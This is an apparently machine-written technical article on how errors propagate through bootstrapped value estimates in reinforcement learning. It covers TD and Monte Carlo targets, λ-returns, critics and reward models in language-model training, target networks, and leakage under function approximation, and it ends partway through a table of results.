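# Error propagation through bootstrapped value estimates in critics and reward models

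## Value estimates, critics and reward models

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to make a sequence of decisions. The goal is to find a rule of behaviour that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Reward often comes late. A chess move may decide a game that ends forty moves later, and the result is then a single number for judging all forty moves. Many methods therefore also train a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of how much reward is still to come from a given point.

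Such a prediction is trained towards a target number, which can simply be the reward that actually followed. Bootstrapping instead builds the target partly from the learner's own current predictions about what comes next. This often speeds up learning, but it also lets a mistake in one prediction spread to others, where it may fade, stay or grow. Developers of large language models use the same method when they train a model with a critic, the model that supplies value estimates during training.

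### States, returns and values

At step t the system is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ and arrives in the next state sₜ₊₁. The policy is the rule of behaviour: it gives each possible action a probability in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return from step t is the total reward from there to the end:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of distant rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of its original weight. At γ = 1, all rewards keep their full weight, which works when every episode ends.

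The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. It belongs to the policy as much as to the state: if the policy improves, the correct value changes too, and last week's accurate estimate becomes wrong. This text writes v(s) for the true value and V(s) for the estimate. Since the return from one step is the reward there plus the discounted return from the next (Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁), true values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

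v(sₜ) = expected value of [rₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁)]

Bootstrapping relies on this equation. If the learner knew the next state's value exactly, one step of experience would give an unbiased sample of the current state's value. In practice, the learner has only an estimate, V(sₜ₊₁), and uses that instead.

### The training targets

The simplest update moves an estimate a fraction α, the step size, of the way towards its target:

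V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[target − V(sₜ)]

The Monte Carlo target is the observed return Gₜ, which contains no predictions. TD(0) uses the temporal-difference (TD) target rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. The TD error is this target minus the current estimate, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, named temporal-difference (TD) methods and gave the first proofs that they converge. In his opening example, a forecaster predicts each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method immediately raises the prediction for days like Monday, whereas a conventional method waits for Saturday's outcome before making any change.

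A small example shows how far apart the two targets can be. An episode passes through states A, B and C and then ends with a reward of 1. There are no other rewards, γ = 1, α = 0.1, and the current value estimates are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. All targets use the estimates from before the update.

| State | Old estimate | TD target | After TD | Monte Carlo target | After Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
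| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |

The episode ended well, yet TD lowered the estimate for A because the estimate for B was low. Only the estimate for C, the last state, was updated directly from the actual reward. On a later pass, C's higher estimate will raise B's, and after that B's will raise A's.

Between the two extremes lie the n-step targets, which use n observed rewards before falling back on a prediction:

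Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

For n = 1 this is the TD target, and once n reaches the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo target. The λ-return averages all of them. If N steps remain in the episode, it is

Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ)[Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + … + λᴺ⁻²Gₜ⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾] + λᴺ⁻¹Gₜ

The weights add up to 1. Lambda (λ), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the target relies on observed return rather than predictions. λ = 0 gives the TD target and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo target. For state A with λ = 0.5, the one-step target of 0.3 has a weight of one half, and the two-step target of 0.6 and the full return of 1 each have a weight of one quarter. The result is 0.55, slightly above the old estimate.

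Training on an estimate can give better predictions than training on the real outcome, as Sutton illustrated with a board game. Suppose a player knows from experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time, then reaches it from a new position and wins. Monte Carlo learning would rate the new position as winning, while TD learning would rate it as bad, which is probably right because the win was luck. In a simulated random walk with five states, Sutton found that λ = 1, which is equivalent to Monte Carlo learning, gave the worst predictions. λ = 0 did best when each small training set was repeated until the estimates settled. With a single pass, the best value was near 0.3, partly because TD(0) passes information back only one state at a time.

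The board-game argument assumes that the 90% figure is right. Sutton conceded this and wrote that errors in such evaluations "will inevitably exist" and affect TD methods in ways that are hard to measure with such an example.

Value estimates can go wrong when nothing outside the learner corrects them. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, the earliest TD method that Sutton knew of, adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, but Samuel never tied the last position to who had won. A function that gives every position the same score makes successive evaluations agree perfectly, but it is useless. To discourage this, Samuel added a fixed term for the difference in pieces, though the adjustable terms could still cancel it. He reported that the program sometimes got worse during long self-play, and Sutton suggested that one possible reason was drift towards evaluations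 with little bearing on winning. The program lacked a firm anchor, meaning a part of the target that comes from outside the learner, such as a final reward or a human label. In the table above, the anchor is the reward of 1 at the end.

### Why the TD update is a semi-gradient

The example kept a separate number for each state. A neural network instead uses function approximation, in which one set of parameters w produces the estimates for all states, so changing one estimate changes others. Training adjusts w to shrink the squared gap between target and estimate.

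With a Monte Carlo target this is ordinary gradient descent, since the observed return does not depend on w. The TD target does depend on w, because V(sₜ₊₁; w) is inside it. Differentiating the whole squared error ½δₜ² would give the update

w ← w + αδₜ[∇V(sₜ; w) − γ∇V(sₜ₊₁; w)]

where ∇V is the direction in which w must move to raise the estimate. TD learning leaves out the second term:

w ← w + αδₜ∇V(sₜ; w)

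This update is a semi-gradient because it treats the target as a constant, although the target depends on the same parameters. The full gradient would also move the later prediction towards the earlier one, even though the later prediction is usually based on more information. Sutton took the gradient of the error against the true expected outcome and only then substituted the next prediction for that unknown outcome, so the target's gradient never enters the update. Without that term, TD does not follow the gradient of the error it appears to reduce, and the usual guarantees for gradient descent do not carry over. An update to V(sₜ) can also change V(sₜ₊₁), and therefore the target.

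Critic training for language models commonly uses a frozen copy of the critic to compute the targets for each round of updates. The targets stay fixed during the round, so training the critic is ordinary regression. Any predictions in the next round's targets come from the updated critic.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes the standard way to fit a language model into this scheme. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A completed response y to a prompt x receives one score R(x, y), all earlier rewards are zero, and γ is usually 1. Many systems also apply a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model, but they still judge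 quality only at the end.

The value of an unfinished response is the expected score if the current policy writes the rest. For a maths problem with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a value of 0.7 means that if the policy continued from this point many times, it would be right 70% of the time.

The choice of target matters a great deal when reward arrives only at the end of a response. With γ = 1, the one-step TD target for every token except the last is the critic's prediction one token later. In a response of 2,000 tokens, 1,999 of the TD targets therefore contain no information from outside the critic, whereas the Monte Carlo target is the final score for all 2,000.

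### The reward model, the critic and the policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a model that stands in for human judgment. Developers first collect comparisons: people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model then learns to give the preferred response the higher score, typically by minimising

−log σ(score of preferred response − score of the other)

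where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would prefer that response. Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, the critic estimates the value of each prefix, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy. For maths and code, an automatic check of the answer often takes the reward model's place.

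Early RLHF systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is an estimate of how much better that token was than the policy's average from the same state. PPO also clips the objective to remove any gain from pushing the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one further outside a band around 1.

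Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to one prompt, then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets that same advantage.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, recount how open-source developers largely dropped critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. They explain that critics use extra memory, add complexity and give unreliable value estimates. More recent critic-based methods have reportedly performed well against GRPO, and interest in critics has returned.

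Reward models and critics are easy to confuse because both score text and usually consist of a language model with an output layer that produces one number. The reward model supplies the reward, and the critic predicts it. A standard reward model scores a finished response and stays fixed while the policy trains. The critic scores every unfinished prefix, must be updated as the policy changes, and has no use after training. If the reward model scores long answers higher than people would, an accurate critic will predict those inflated scores. Monte Carlo targets cannot correct this error because they are computed from the reward model's scores rather than from human judgments.

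### Two places where the critic's predictions enter

PPO usually takes its advantages from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). GAE adds up the TD errors from the current token onward, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This equals the λ-return minus the current estimate V(sₜ). In the earlier example, the TD errors at A, B and C are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At λ = 0, the advantage at A is −0.2, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat what it did there. At λ = 1, the three errors add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the estimate of 0.5, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat it, even though the episode and critic are the same. The effect is stronger in longer episodes. At λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, the TD error that contains the final reward has a weight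 of only about 0.006 for a token 100 steps earlier.

At λ = 1, the advantage still includes the critic's prediction V(sₜ) as a baseline. The baseline depends on the state and not on the token chosen, so subtracting it changes how noisy the policy's updates are but not their average direction. When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later states, and errors in those can bias the average direction.

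The critic's own training target is a separate matter. Many implementations build it by adding the old estimate back to the advantage:

target for V(sₜ) = Âₜ + V(sₜ)

which is the λ-return again. Nothing requires the two calculations to share one λ. The critic lambda is the λ in the critic's target, and the policy lambda is the λ in the policy's advantage. Qi and colleagues, for instance, ran one version of their method with a policy lambda of 0.99 and a critic lambda of 1, so that the critic trained on the final score alone while the policy's advantages still contained predictions. Wei and colleagues describe a critic lambda of 1 as the typical choice when the two differ.

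Suppose the correct value of B in the example is 0.5 and the critic's estimate of 0.3 is wrong. With a policy lambda of 0, the advantage at A is −0.2 instead of zero, so the policy learns to avoid a harmless action. With a critic lambda of 0, the error also lowers the target for A from 0.5 to 0.3, which carries it into the critic's later predictions. A critic lambda of 1 prevents this because A's target is then the observed return. The error can still affect the policy, but it can affect the critic only indirectly, by changing the responses the policy writes.

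A standard preference-trained reward model learns from human comparisons, not from TD targets built on its own predictions. Its errors come from sources such as too few comparisons, inconsistent annotators, or responses unlike those in its training data. Reward models learn from their own outputs only in special designs. Some process reward models, which score each step of a solution, learn from TD targets, and some judge models learn from their own verdicts.

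## How an initial error moves through the targets and when it fades

In the three-state example, TD learning lowered the estimate for A after a successful episode because the estimate for B was too low. Such an error is easiest to follow when a table holds a separate estimate for every state, the policy stays fixed, and there is enough data to average each target exactly.

### The error recursion

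Suppose that in each round the learner replaces every estimate with the average of its TD target. Write e(s) = V(s) − v(s) for the error at state s, and s′ for the next state. The new estimate is the average of r + γV(s′), while the true value is the average of r + γv(s′). Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards:

new e(s) = γ × average of e(s′) over the next states

No reward follows the end of an episode, so the learner can set the value there to exactly zero. The error there is also zero. With γ = 1 and a true value of 1 at every state, the errors in the example develop like this:

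| Round | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each error moves one state towards the start of the episode and then disappears. The estimate for A gets worse in the first round because B's larger error replaces A's own. No error returns to the state it came from, since the episode never visits a state twice.

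In a task with loops, a state's error feeds back into its own later targets. If a state leads back to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode, its error shrinks to 90% of its size each round even at γ = 1, because one target in ten contains no prediction.

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the recursion gives a general limit:

largest new error ≤ γ × largest old error

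An update with this property for some γ below 1 is a contraction. Murphy gives the same inequality for value iteration, a related method that also picks the best action at each step. At γ = 0.9 the largest error falls below a tenth of its initial size within 22 rounds, and at γ = 0.99 within 230. Bootstrapping alone therefore does not make a bias permanent. Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* that TD and Monte Carlo learning both reach the true values when those values are stored in a table. The next section covers the lasting bias that can appear when states share parameters.

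At γ = 1 the inequality shows only that the largest error cannot grow. The error still fades because episodes end. After k rounds, the error at a state is at most the largest initial error times the probability that an episode from that state is still running after k steps. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, note that the update is still a contraction if each state's error is suitably weighted. In the example, dividing each error by the number of steps left is enough, and each round then multiplies the largest weighted error by at most 2/3. In a chain of 1,000 steps, the same weighting guarantees a factor of only 0.999.

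### Convergence from sampled experience

A real learner sees individual transitions, not exact averages. Sutton's 1988 proof covered the mean of the TD(0) estimates, and Peter Dayan extended it to other values of λ in 1992. Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *TD(λ) Converges with Probability 1*, called convergence of the mean a very weak criterion. A series of independent random numbers can have the right mean without ever settling down. They proved that the estimates themselves converge with probability 1, for a slightly modified form of the algorithm. Jaakkola and colleagues proved this for table estimates under these conditions:

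- The task has finitely many states, and every episode eventually ends.
- Training episodes can reach every state.
- The rewards have finite variance.
- The step sizes for each state add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The product γλ is below 1.

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the fourth condition. Their infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of their squares makes the noise die out. The last condition excludes only undiscounted Monte Carlo learning, which converges anyway because it averages observed returns. None of the conditions restricts the initial estimates.

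In practice, developers often keep the step size constant. For this case, the survey *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) gives a bound on the mean squared error with two terms. The term for the initial error shrinks by a constant factor with each update, while the term for noise stays at a level proportional to the step size. A smaller step size therefore reduces the noise term but makes the initial error fade more slowly.

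### Why fading can take many rounds

Dayan and Sejnowski warned that convergence can be too slow for real problems. One reason is that one-step targets carry information back only one state at a time.

Longer look-ahead speeds this up. Kearns and Singh, in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, studied a learner that collects a fixed number of fresh trajectories from every state in each round and replaces its estimates with the average target. With n-step targets, their bound multiplies the old error by γⁿ. With λ-returns, the factor is

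γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)

At γ = 0.99, each update multiplies the previous error in the bound by 0.99 for λ = 0, about 0.83 for λ = 0.95, and zero for λ = 1. The bound also includes a sampling error, which grows with longer look-ahead (higher λ). In the paper's test on a ring of five states, estimates with longer look-ahead converged faster but had a larger final error. The paper proposed starting with long look-ahead and shortening it as the estimates improve.

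At γ = 1, the factor equals 1 for every λ below 1, so this bound does not guarantee that the error fades. The bound is a worst case that ignores how soon an episode ends. For a chain of known length, the error can be calculated exactly, as in the illustration below, which is not a published result.

This example uses an undiscounted chain in which every step leads to one next state and the only reward comes at the end. The critic starts with the same error b at every non-terminal state. In each round, it computes λ-return targets from the old estimates and then fits them exactly. A state with D transitions left has D − 1 non-terminal states between it and the end.

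The λ-return is a weighted average of n-step targets. The n-step target carries the error of the state n steps ahead, and the full return carries none. The error after one more round is therefore

eₖ₊₁(D) = (1 − λ)[eₖ(D−1) + λeₖ(D−2) + … + λᴰ⁻²eₖ(1)]

These weights are also the probabilities in a simple random process. A walk moves forward from the state and, at each of the D − 1 later states, stops with probability 1 − λ. It stops at the nth later state with probability (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and the target then uses the prediction at that state. If the walk never stops, the target uses the real reward. After one round, the remaining error is b times the probability that the walk stops.

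The prediction at a stopping point came from the previous round, and a walk from that point describes its target in the same way. Tracing an estimate back through k rounds joins k such walks end to end. The initial error survives only if all k of them stop before the end of the chain, which means at least k stops among D − 1 independent chances:

error after k rounds = b × P(Binomial(D − 1, 1 − λ) ≥ k)

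At λ = 0, the walk stops at every state. The error keeps its full size for D − 1 rounds and disappears in round D, so the correction moves back one state per round. At λ = 1, the walk never stops, so a single round removes the error. For λ between 0 and 1, the correction moves back about 1/(1 − λ) states per round, which is 20 states at λ = 0.95. The table gives the number of rounds needed to at least halve the initial error.

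| λ | 100 transitions left | 1,000 transitions left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The error also fades at an uneven rate. At λ = 0.95 and D = 1,000, about 99.9% of it remains after 30 rounds, 94% after 40, 52% after 50 and 9% after 60. Someone who watched this state for only the first 30 rounds could easily conclude that the error was permanent.

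While the correction moves back through the states, the policy can receive a false signal. With a policy λ of 0, the error in the advantage is the error at the next state minus the error at the current one. These errors cancel where both equal b, but leave −b at the boundary, where the next state has been corrected and the current one has not. If the critic was initially too optimistic and also trains with λ = 0, the action at that boundary looks worse than it was by b, and the boundary moves back one state each round.

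A formula in Dayan and Sejnowski covers the chain as a special case. For undiscounted tasks with a reward at the end, an exact refit multiplies the list of errors by the matrix (1 − λ)Q(I − λQ)⁻¹, where Q holds the probabilities of moving from one non-terminal state to another. In the chain, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.

Singh and Dayan, in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, calculated how bias and noise develop together for table estimates. On a random walk with 19 states, their curve matched the average of more than three million simulated runs to four decimal places. In another task, the λ that most reduced the total error in the next update was higher when the initial bias was higher. But when they adjusted the step size to hold the final noise at a set level, bias faded fastest at a λ below 1. The chain calculation uses exact averages, which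 contain no noise, so it makes λ = 1 look better than it often is.

### What removes the anchor

The correction in the chain starts from the final reward and the known value of zero after it. A continuing task never ends, so only the discount reduces an error common to all states. Halving that error takes 69 rounds at γ = 0.99, about 690 at γ = 0.999 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.9999.

At γ = 1, an error shared by all states never fades. Methods for continuing tasks without a discount subtract the average reward per step to keep the sums finite. Chen and Maguluri explain that this update is not a contraction in any norm, but under suitable conditions it contracts the span, which is the largest error minus the smallest. If the estimates for two states are too high by 3 and 5, repeated updates can bring both errors to the same number, but they don't drive that number to zero, because the rewards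 determine only the differences between states' values and not their overall level. The shared error doesn't affect a policy that only compares states, but it matters to anyone who reads the estimate as a forecast of the return.

Truncating episodes can also keep an error in the targets. Training often cuts a long episode at a step limit and uses the critic's prediction at the cut in place of the missing rewards, so the target contains a prediction even at λ = 1. If every episode is cut before its end, an error b common to all states returns in full in every undiscounted target, regardless of λ. If 90% of runs from every state are cut and 10% reach the real end, the error at λ = 1 shrinks by only a tenth per round, whereas without cuts it would disappear in one round.

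In code, a flag provides this anchor by marking the next state as terminal. When the flag is on, the update in Murphy multiplies the next prediction by zero. A program that also sets the flag when an episode is cut short gives the critic a false anchor, because the critic learns that no reward would have followed.

Finally, the policy may change before the correction arrives. The convergence theorem assumes a fixed policy, but critics usually train alongside one that is improving. Suppose the chance of earning the final reward in a 1,000-step chain rises steadily from 30% to 80% over 1,000 rounds. At λ = 0, a real outcome takes all 1,000 rounds to affect the first state's estimate, which then reflects the 30% policy even though the current chance is 80%. At λ = 0.95, the estimate is about 50 rounds out of date, an error of about 0.025. In a discounted task, if the true values change by at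 most d per round, the error can settle as high as d/(1 − γ), which is 100d at γ = 0.99.

### Target networks

A target network is a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the predictions in the targets while the critic itself continues to train. It became standard after DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to refresh the copy. A hard update overwrites it with the current critic at fixed intervals. A soft update moves it a little at every step:

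w⁻ ← τw + (1 − τ)w⁻

Here w⁻ are the copy's parameters, w are the critic's, and τ is a small number such as 0.001. In language-model training, the frozen critic that computes each round's targets works like a target network with a hard update every round.

A target network slows the correction of an initial error because it computes targets from a delayed copy of the critic. In a continuing task with γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and the same error at every state, each update of the whole table without a target network multiplies the error by 0.999, so halving it takes about 690 updates. If the copy refreshes only every 50 updates, the critic moves almost all the way to its targets within each interval, but those targets still contain 99% of the copy's error. Each interval therefore removes about 1% of the error, and halving it takes about 3,500 updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)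 notes that learning cannot progress if the copy never changes.

Each time the target network is refreshed, it brings the critic's remaining errors back into the targets. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that target networks stabilise the path of the updates "but do not change their destination". *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) similarly concludes that, when step sizes shrink towards zero, a periodically updated target network does not improve long-run convergence, and that TD learning with such a network diverges if ordinary TD learning does.

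With a constant step size and shared parameters, the delay can determine whether training is stable. Fellows and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, a suitable refresh interval can give convergence where ordinary TD learning is unstable. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) studies a method that learns each action's value as a weighted sum of features. Under explicit conditions, long enough intervals or slow enough soft updates lead exactly to a solution of the equation that the undelayed method is also meant to solve. Intermediate intervals have no such general guarantee.

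Delayed targets add stability but rely on older information. Pleiss and colleagues tracked DQN between target network updates on four small Atari-like games. In 97.8% of snapshots, the current network was closer to the next target network than the one in use was, on average by about a third. Their method keeps the delayed targets but trains on the transitions where old and current predictions agree most closely. On a set of ten Atari games, it raised the median peak score by 38%.

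## How approximation errors spread and add up over long tasks

A critic that shares parameters across states often cannot match every true value at once, and the remaining mismatch is its approximation error. Bootstrapping can copy this error into states whose values the critic could otherwise have learned exactly. Training eventually removes errors in a table's initial values, but the copied error remains even with stable training and unlimited data from the policy being evaluated.

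Suppose half of all episodes start in state Z, move to state A and then end with a reward of 1. The other half start in state B and end with a reward of 0. With γ = 1, the true values are 1 for Z and A and 0 for B. The critic's inputs do not distinguish A from B, so it gives them a single shared estimate, while Z has its own. A and B occur equally often, so their shared estimate settles at 0.5 whichever target the critic uses.

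Every episode from Z returns 1, so Monte Carlo learning finds the correct value for Z. The one-step TD target for Z is the estimate for A, which is 0.5, so TD learning settles at 0.5 for Z and further training does not correct it. If a long chain of states leads to Z, the TD estimate for every state in the chain also settles at 0.5.

With λ-returns, the random walk from the earlier chain calculation stops at A with probability 1 − λ. Every earlier state therefore takes on a fraction 1 − λ of A's error, however far it is from A. At λ = 0.95, the error of 0.5 at A becomes 0.025 at Z and at every state before it. The error doesn't feed back into A, because A's own target contains only the real reward.

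### How much worse than the best fit

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) bounded this kind of bias in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. They studied critics that compute each value as a weighted sum of fixed features and learn from one endless run of the policy. They proved that TD(λ) converges with probability 1 for these critics, given suitable step sizes and some technical conditions. They measured error as a root mean square over states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it.

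Let B be the error of the best available fit, the weighted sum of features closest to the true values. Monte Carlo learning converges to this fit. Let E be the error of the TD solution. The theorem gives

E ≤ B × (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

At λ = 0 the factor is 1/(1 − γ). A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter bound, whose factor at λ = 0 is 1/√(1 − γ²).

Both bounds follow from one short argument. An exact update of all the values multiplies their distance from the truth by at most

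κ = γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)

which is also the factor in Kearns and Singh's bound. The critic cannot usually represent the updated values, so it moves to the nearest weighted sum of features, and this step never increases a distance. At the TD solution, the two steps together change nothing. The gap between the TD solution and the best fit is therefore at most κE. Adding the gap between the best fit and the truth gives E ≤ κE + B, which rearranges to the first bound. The two gaps are also at right angles in the geometry of weighted squared error, so Pythagoras' theorem gives E² ≤ κ²E² + B², which rearranges to the tighter one.

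At γ = 0.99, the bounds allow the TD solution to have an error this many times that of the best fit:

| λ | First bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the features can represent the true values exactly, B is zero and TD learning finds those values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy wrote that the bound "strongly suggests" higher accuracy at higher λ, but noted that experiments often showed faster learning at lower λ. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, both factors are infinite for any λ below 1, so the length of the episode has to limit the error instead.

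*Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (2020) proves that the bound is sharp up to a constant and that, over a broad class of problems, TD learning has the best worst-case factor, also up to a constant, of any method that learns from single transitions. With whole trajectories, TD(λ) can bring the factor as close to 1 as desired. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (2023) reports that least-squares TD, which solves for the TD solution directly, is similarly near-optimal in many off-policy settings, where the data come from a different policy.

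### An error that leaks along a chain

These bounds limit the total error but do not show where it appears. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) works out where the error appears in a chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any state above 0, the policy moves up one state with probability p and down one with probability q = 1 − p. From state 0 it always moves to state 1. All rewards are zero, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The critic can represent every value correctly except at state 0, where its estimate is fixed at α > 0.

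A Monte Carlo fit is wrong only at state 0. TD learning settles where each of the other estimates equals its own average target:

V(s) = γ[pV(s+1) + qV(s−1)]

Trying a solution of the form V(s) = αrˢ turns this into a quadratic equation, pγr² − r + qγ = 0, with the smaller root

r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

The larger root is above 1 and would make the estimates grow without limit along the chain. TD updates in this chain cannot produce that from a bounded start, so the estimates settle at αrˢ with the smaller root. For p = 0.4, the error fades with distance as follows:

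| γ | r | Error left ten states away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.956 | 64% |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 95% |

Penedones and colleagues called this "leakage propagation". As γ approaches 1, the error stops fading and the whole chain settles near α. Neighbouring states feed errors back to each other here, but the discount shrinks the error each time, so it cannot grow without bound.

The chain also shows how loose the bounds can be. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.4, the visit-weighted error of the TD solution is 2.2 times that of the best fit, while the bounds allow ratios of 100 and 7.1. The ratio stays below 2.5 even as γ approaches 1. The policy spends a sixth of its time at state 0, so the unavoidable error there makes up a large part of the total.

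Penedones and colleagues explained the leak with a 2018 result by Yann Ollivier. It applies to reversible policies, which make each transition as often as its reverse. For such a policy, TD(0) carries out gradient descent on

γ × D + (1 − γ) × M

Here M is the mean squared value error, and D is half the mean squared difference between the errors of successive states. At γ = 0.99, D has 99 times the weight of M. Minimizing D alone would give every state in the chain an error of α, while minimizing M alone would give every state except the first an error of zero. The gradual decay is a compromise between these two solutions.

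The same paper tested leakage in a simulated plane with walls. An agent took random steps, and small circular zones gave a reward of 30. With γ = 0.99, a small neural network learned values from 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps, using the agent's coordinates as input. The paper checked the estimates against averages of 1,000 simulated runs from each point on a grid.

In one map, a wall completely separated two rooms and only the lower room had a reward, so the true value in the upper room was zero. Points just across the wall from each other had almost the same coordinates, so the network blurred the values across it. With Monte Carlo targets, the overestimate stayed in a narrow band above the wall. With TD targets, it spread over much of the upper room, and the values in the lower room appeared too low.

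The input representation was part of the cause. When the researchers transformed the coordinates of another map by hand so that points on opposite sides of a wall were far apart, TD's error fell sharply. Representations that a network learned from the trajectories also helped, though less. One of these was a set of predictions of the agent's average future position, which the researchers trained with Monte Carlo targets because TD targets would have brought the leakage back.

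This small 2018 experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is in large models. In their 2019 follow-up, Penedones and colleagues noted that even with linear features, TD is known to beat Monte Carlo learning on some problems and lose on others. Their method trained several Monte Carlo networks and used the spread of the networks' predictions as a confidence interval for each state's value. It kept TD targets that fell inside the interval and replaced those outside with the interval's midpoint. In most tests, it did about as well as the better of TD and Monte Carlo.

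Networks trained with bootstrapping may also share less between states than these examples assume. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) measured how an update at one moment of an Atari game affected the TD loss at nearby moments. When the targets were observed returns or the values of an already trained network, an update usually also reduced the loss at moments up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning, which bootstraps, the reduction was more than ten times smaller. In Ms. Pac-Man, raising λ made the updates for neighbouring states more alike. Less sharing could reduce leakage, but the critic also learns less about one state from experience in another.

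### Why a small TD error can hide a large value error

Developers can watch the TD error during training, but usually cannot see the value error because they do not know the true values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed how badly the first can represent the second. They studied the Bellman error, which is an estimate minus its average TD target, or the average TD error with its sign reversed. With e(s) again standing for the value error, the Bellman equation gives

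Bellman error at s = e(s) − γ × average of e(s′) over the next states

Errors that neighbouring states share almost cancel in the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If the error is instead +1 or −1 at random in each state, the Bellman error averages about 1 in size, although the estimates are no further from the truth. A critic that is too high by 100 everywhere also has a Bellman error of 1. At this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

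In an extreme case, an undiscounted episode has 1,000 steps and a single reward, always 1, at the end. If the critic predicts 0.5 at every step, its TD error is zero at 999 steps and 0.5 at the last. The mean squared TD error is only 0.00025, yet every prediction is wrong by half the reward. Smooth estimates can therefore be inaccurate, both in a critic and in a reward model that scores each step.

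Missing data can also let a critic reach zero Bellman error with wrong values. Suppose one state leads to another, neither gives a reward, and the training data contain only the transition out of the first. If the critic assigns the first state any value C and the second C/γ, the Bellman error on the data is zero, although the true value of both states is zero. Nothing in the data corrects the estimate for the second state, which the first state's target depends on.

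Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot-control tasks with three methods: Bellman residual minimisation, which follows the full gradient of the squared TD error; fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the usual semi-gradient with a target network; and a method that uses Monte Carlo targets. With a million transitions from the policy being evaluated, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error but typically the highest value error.

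The contrast grew when the researchers added random noise to the actions that produced the data. These are their results for a simulated humanoid, with the value error as a share of the average true value:

| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | No added noise | 1.11 | 6% |
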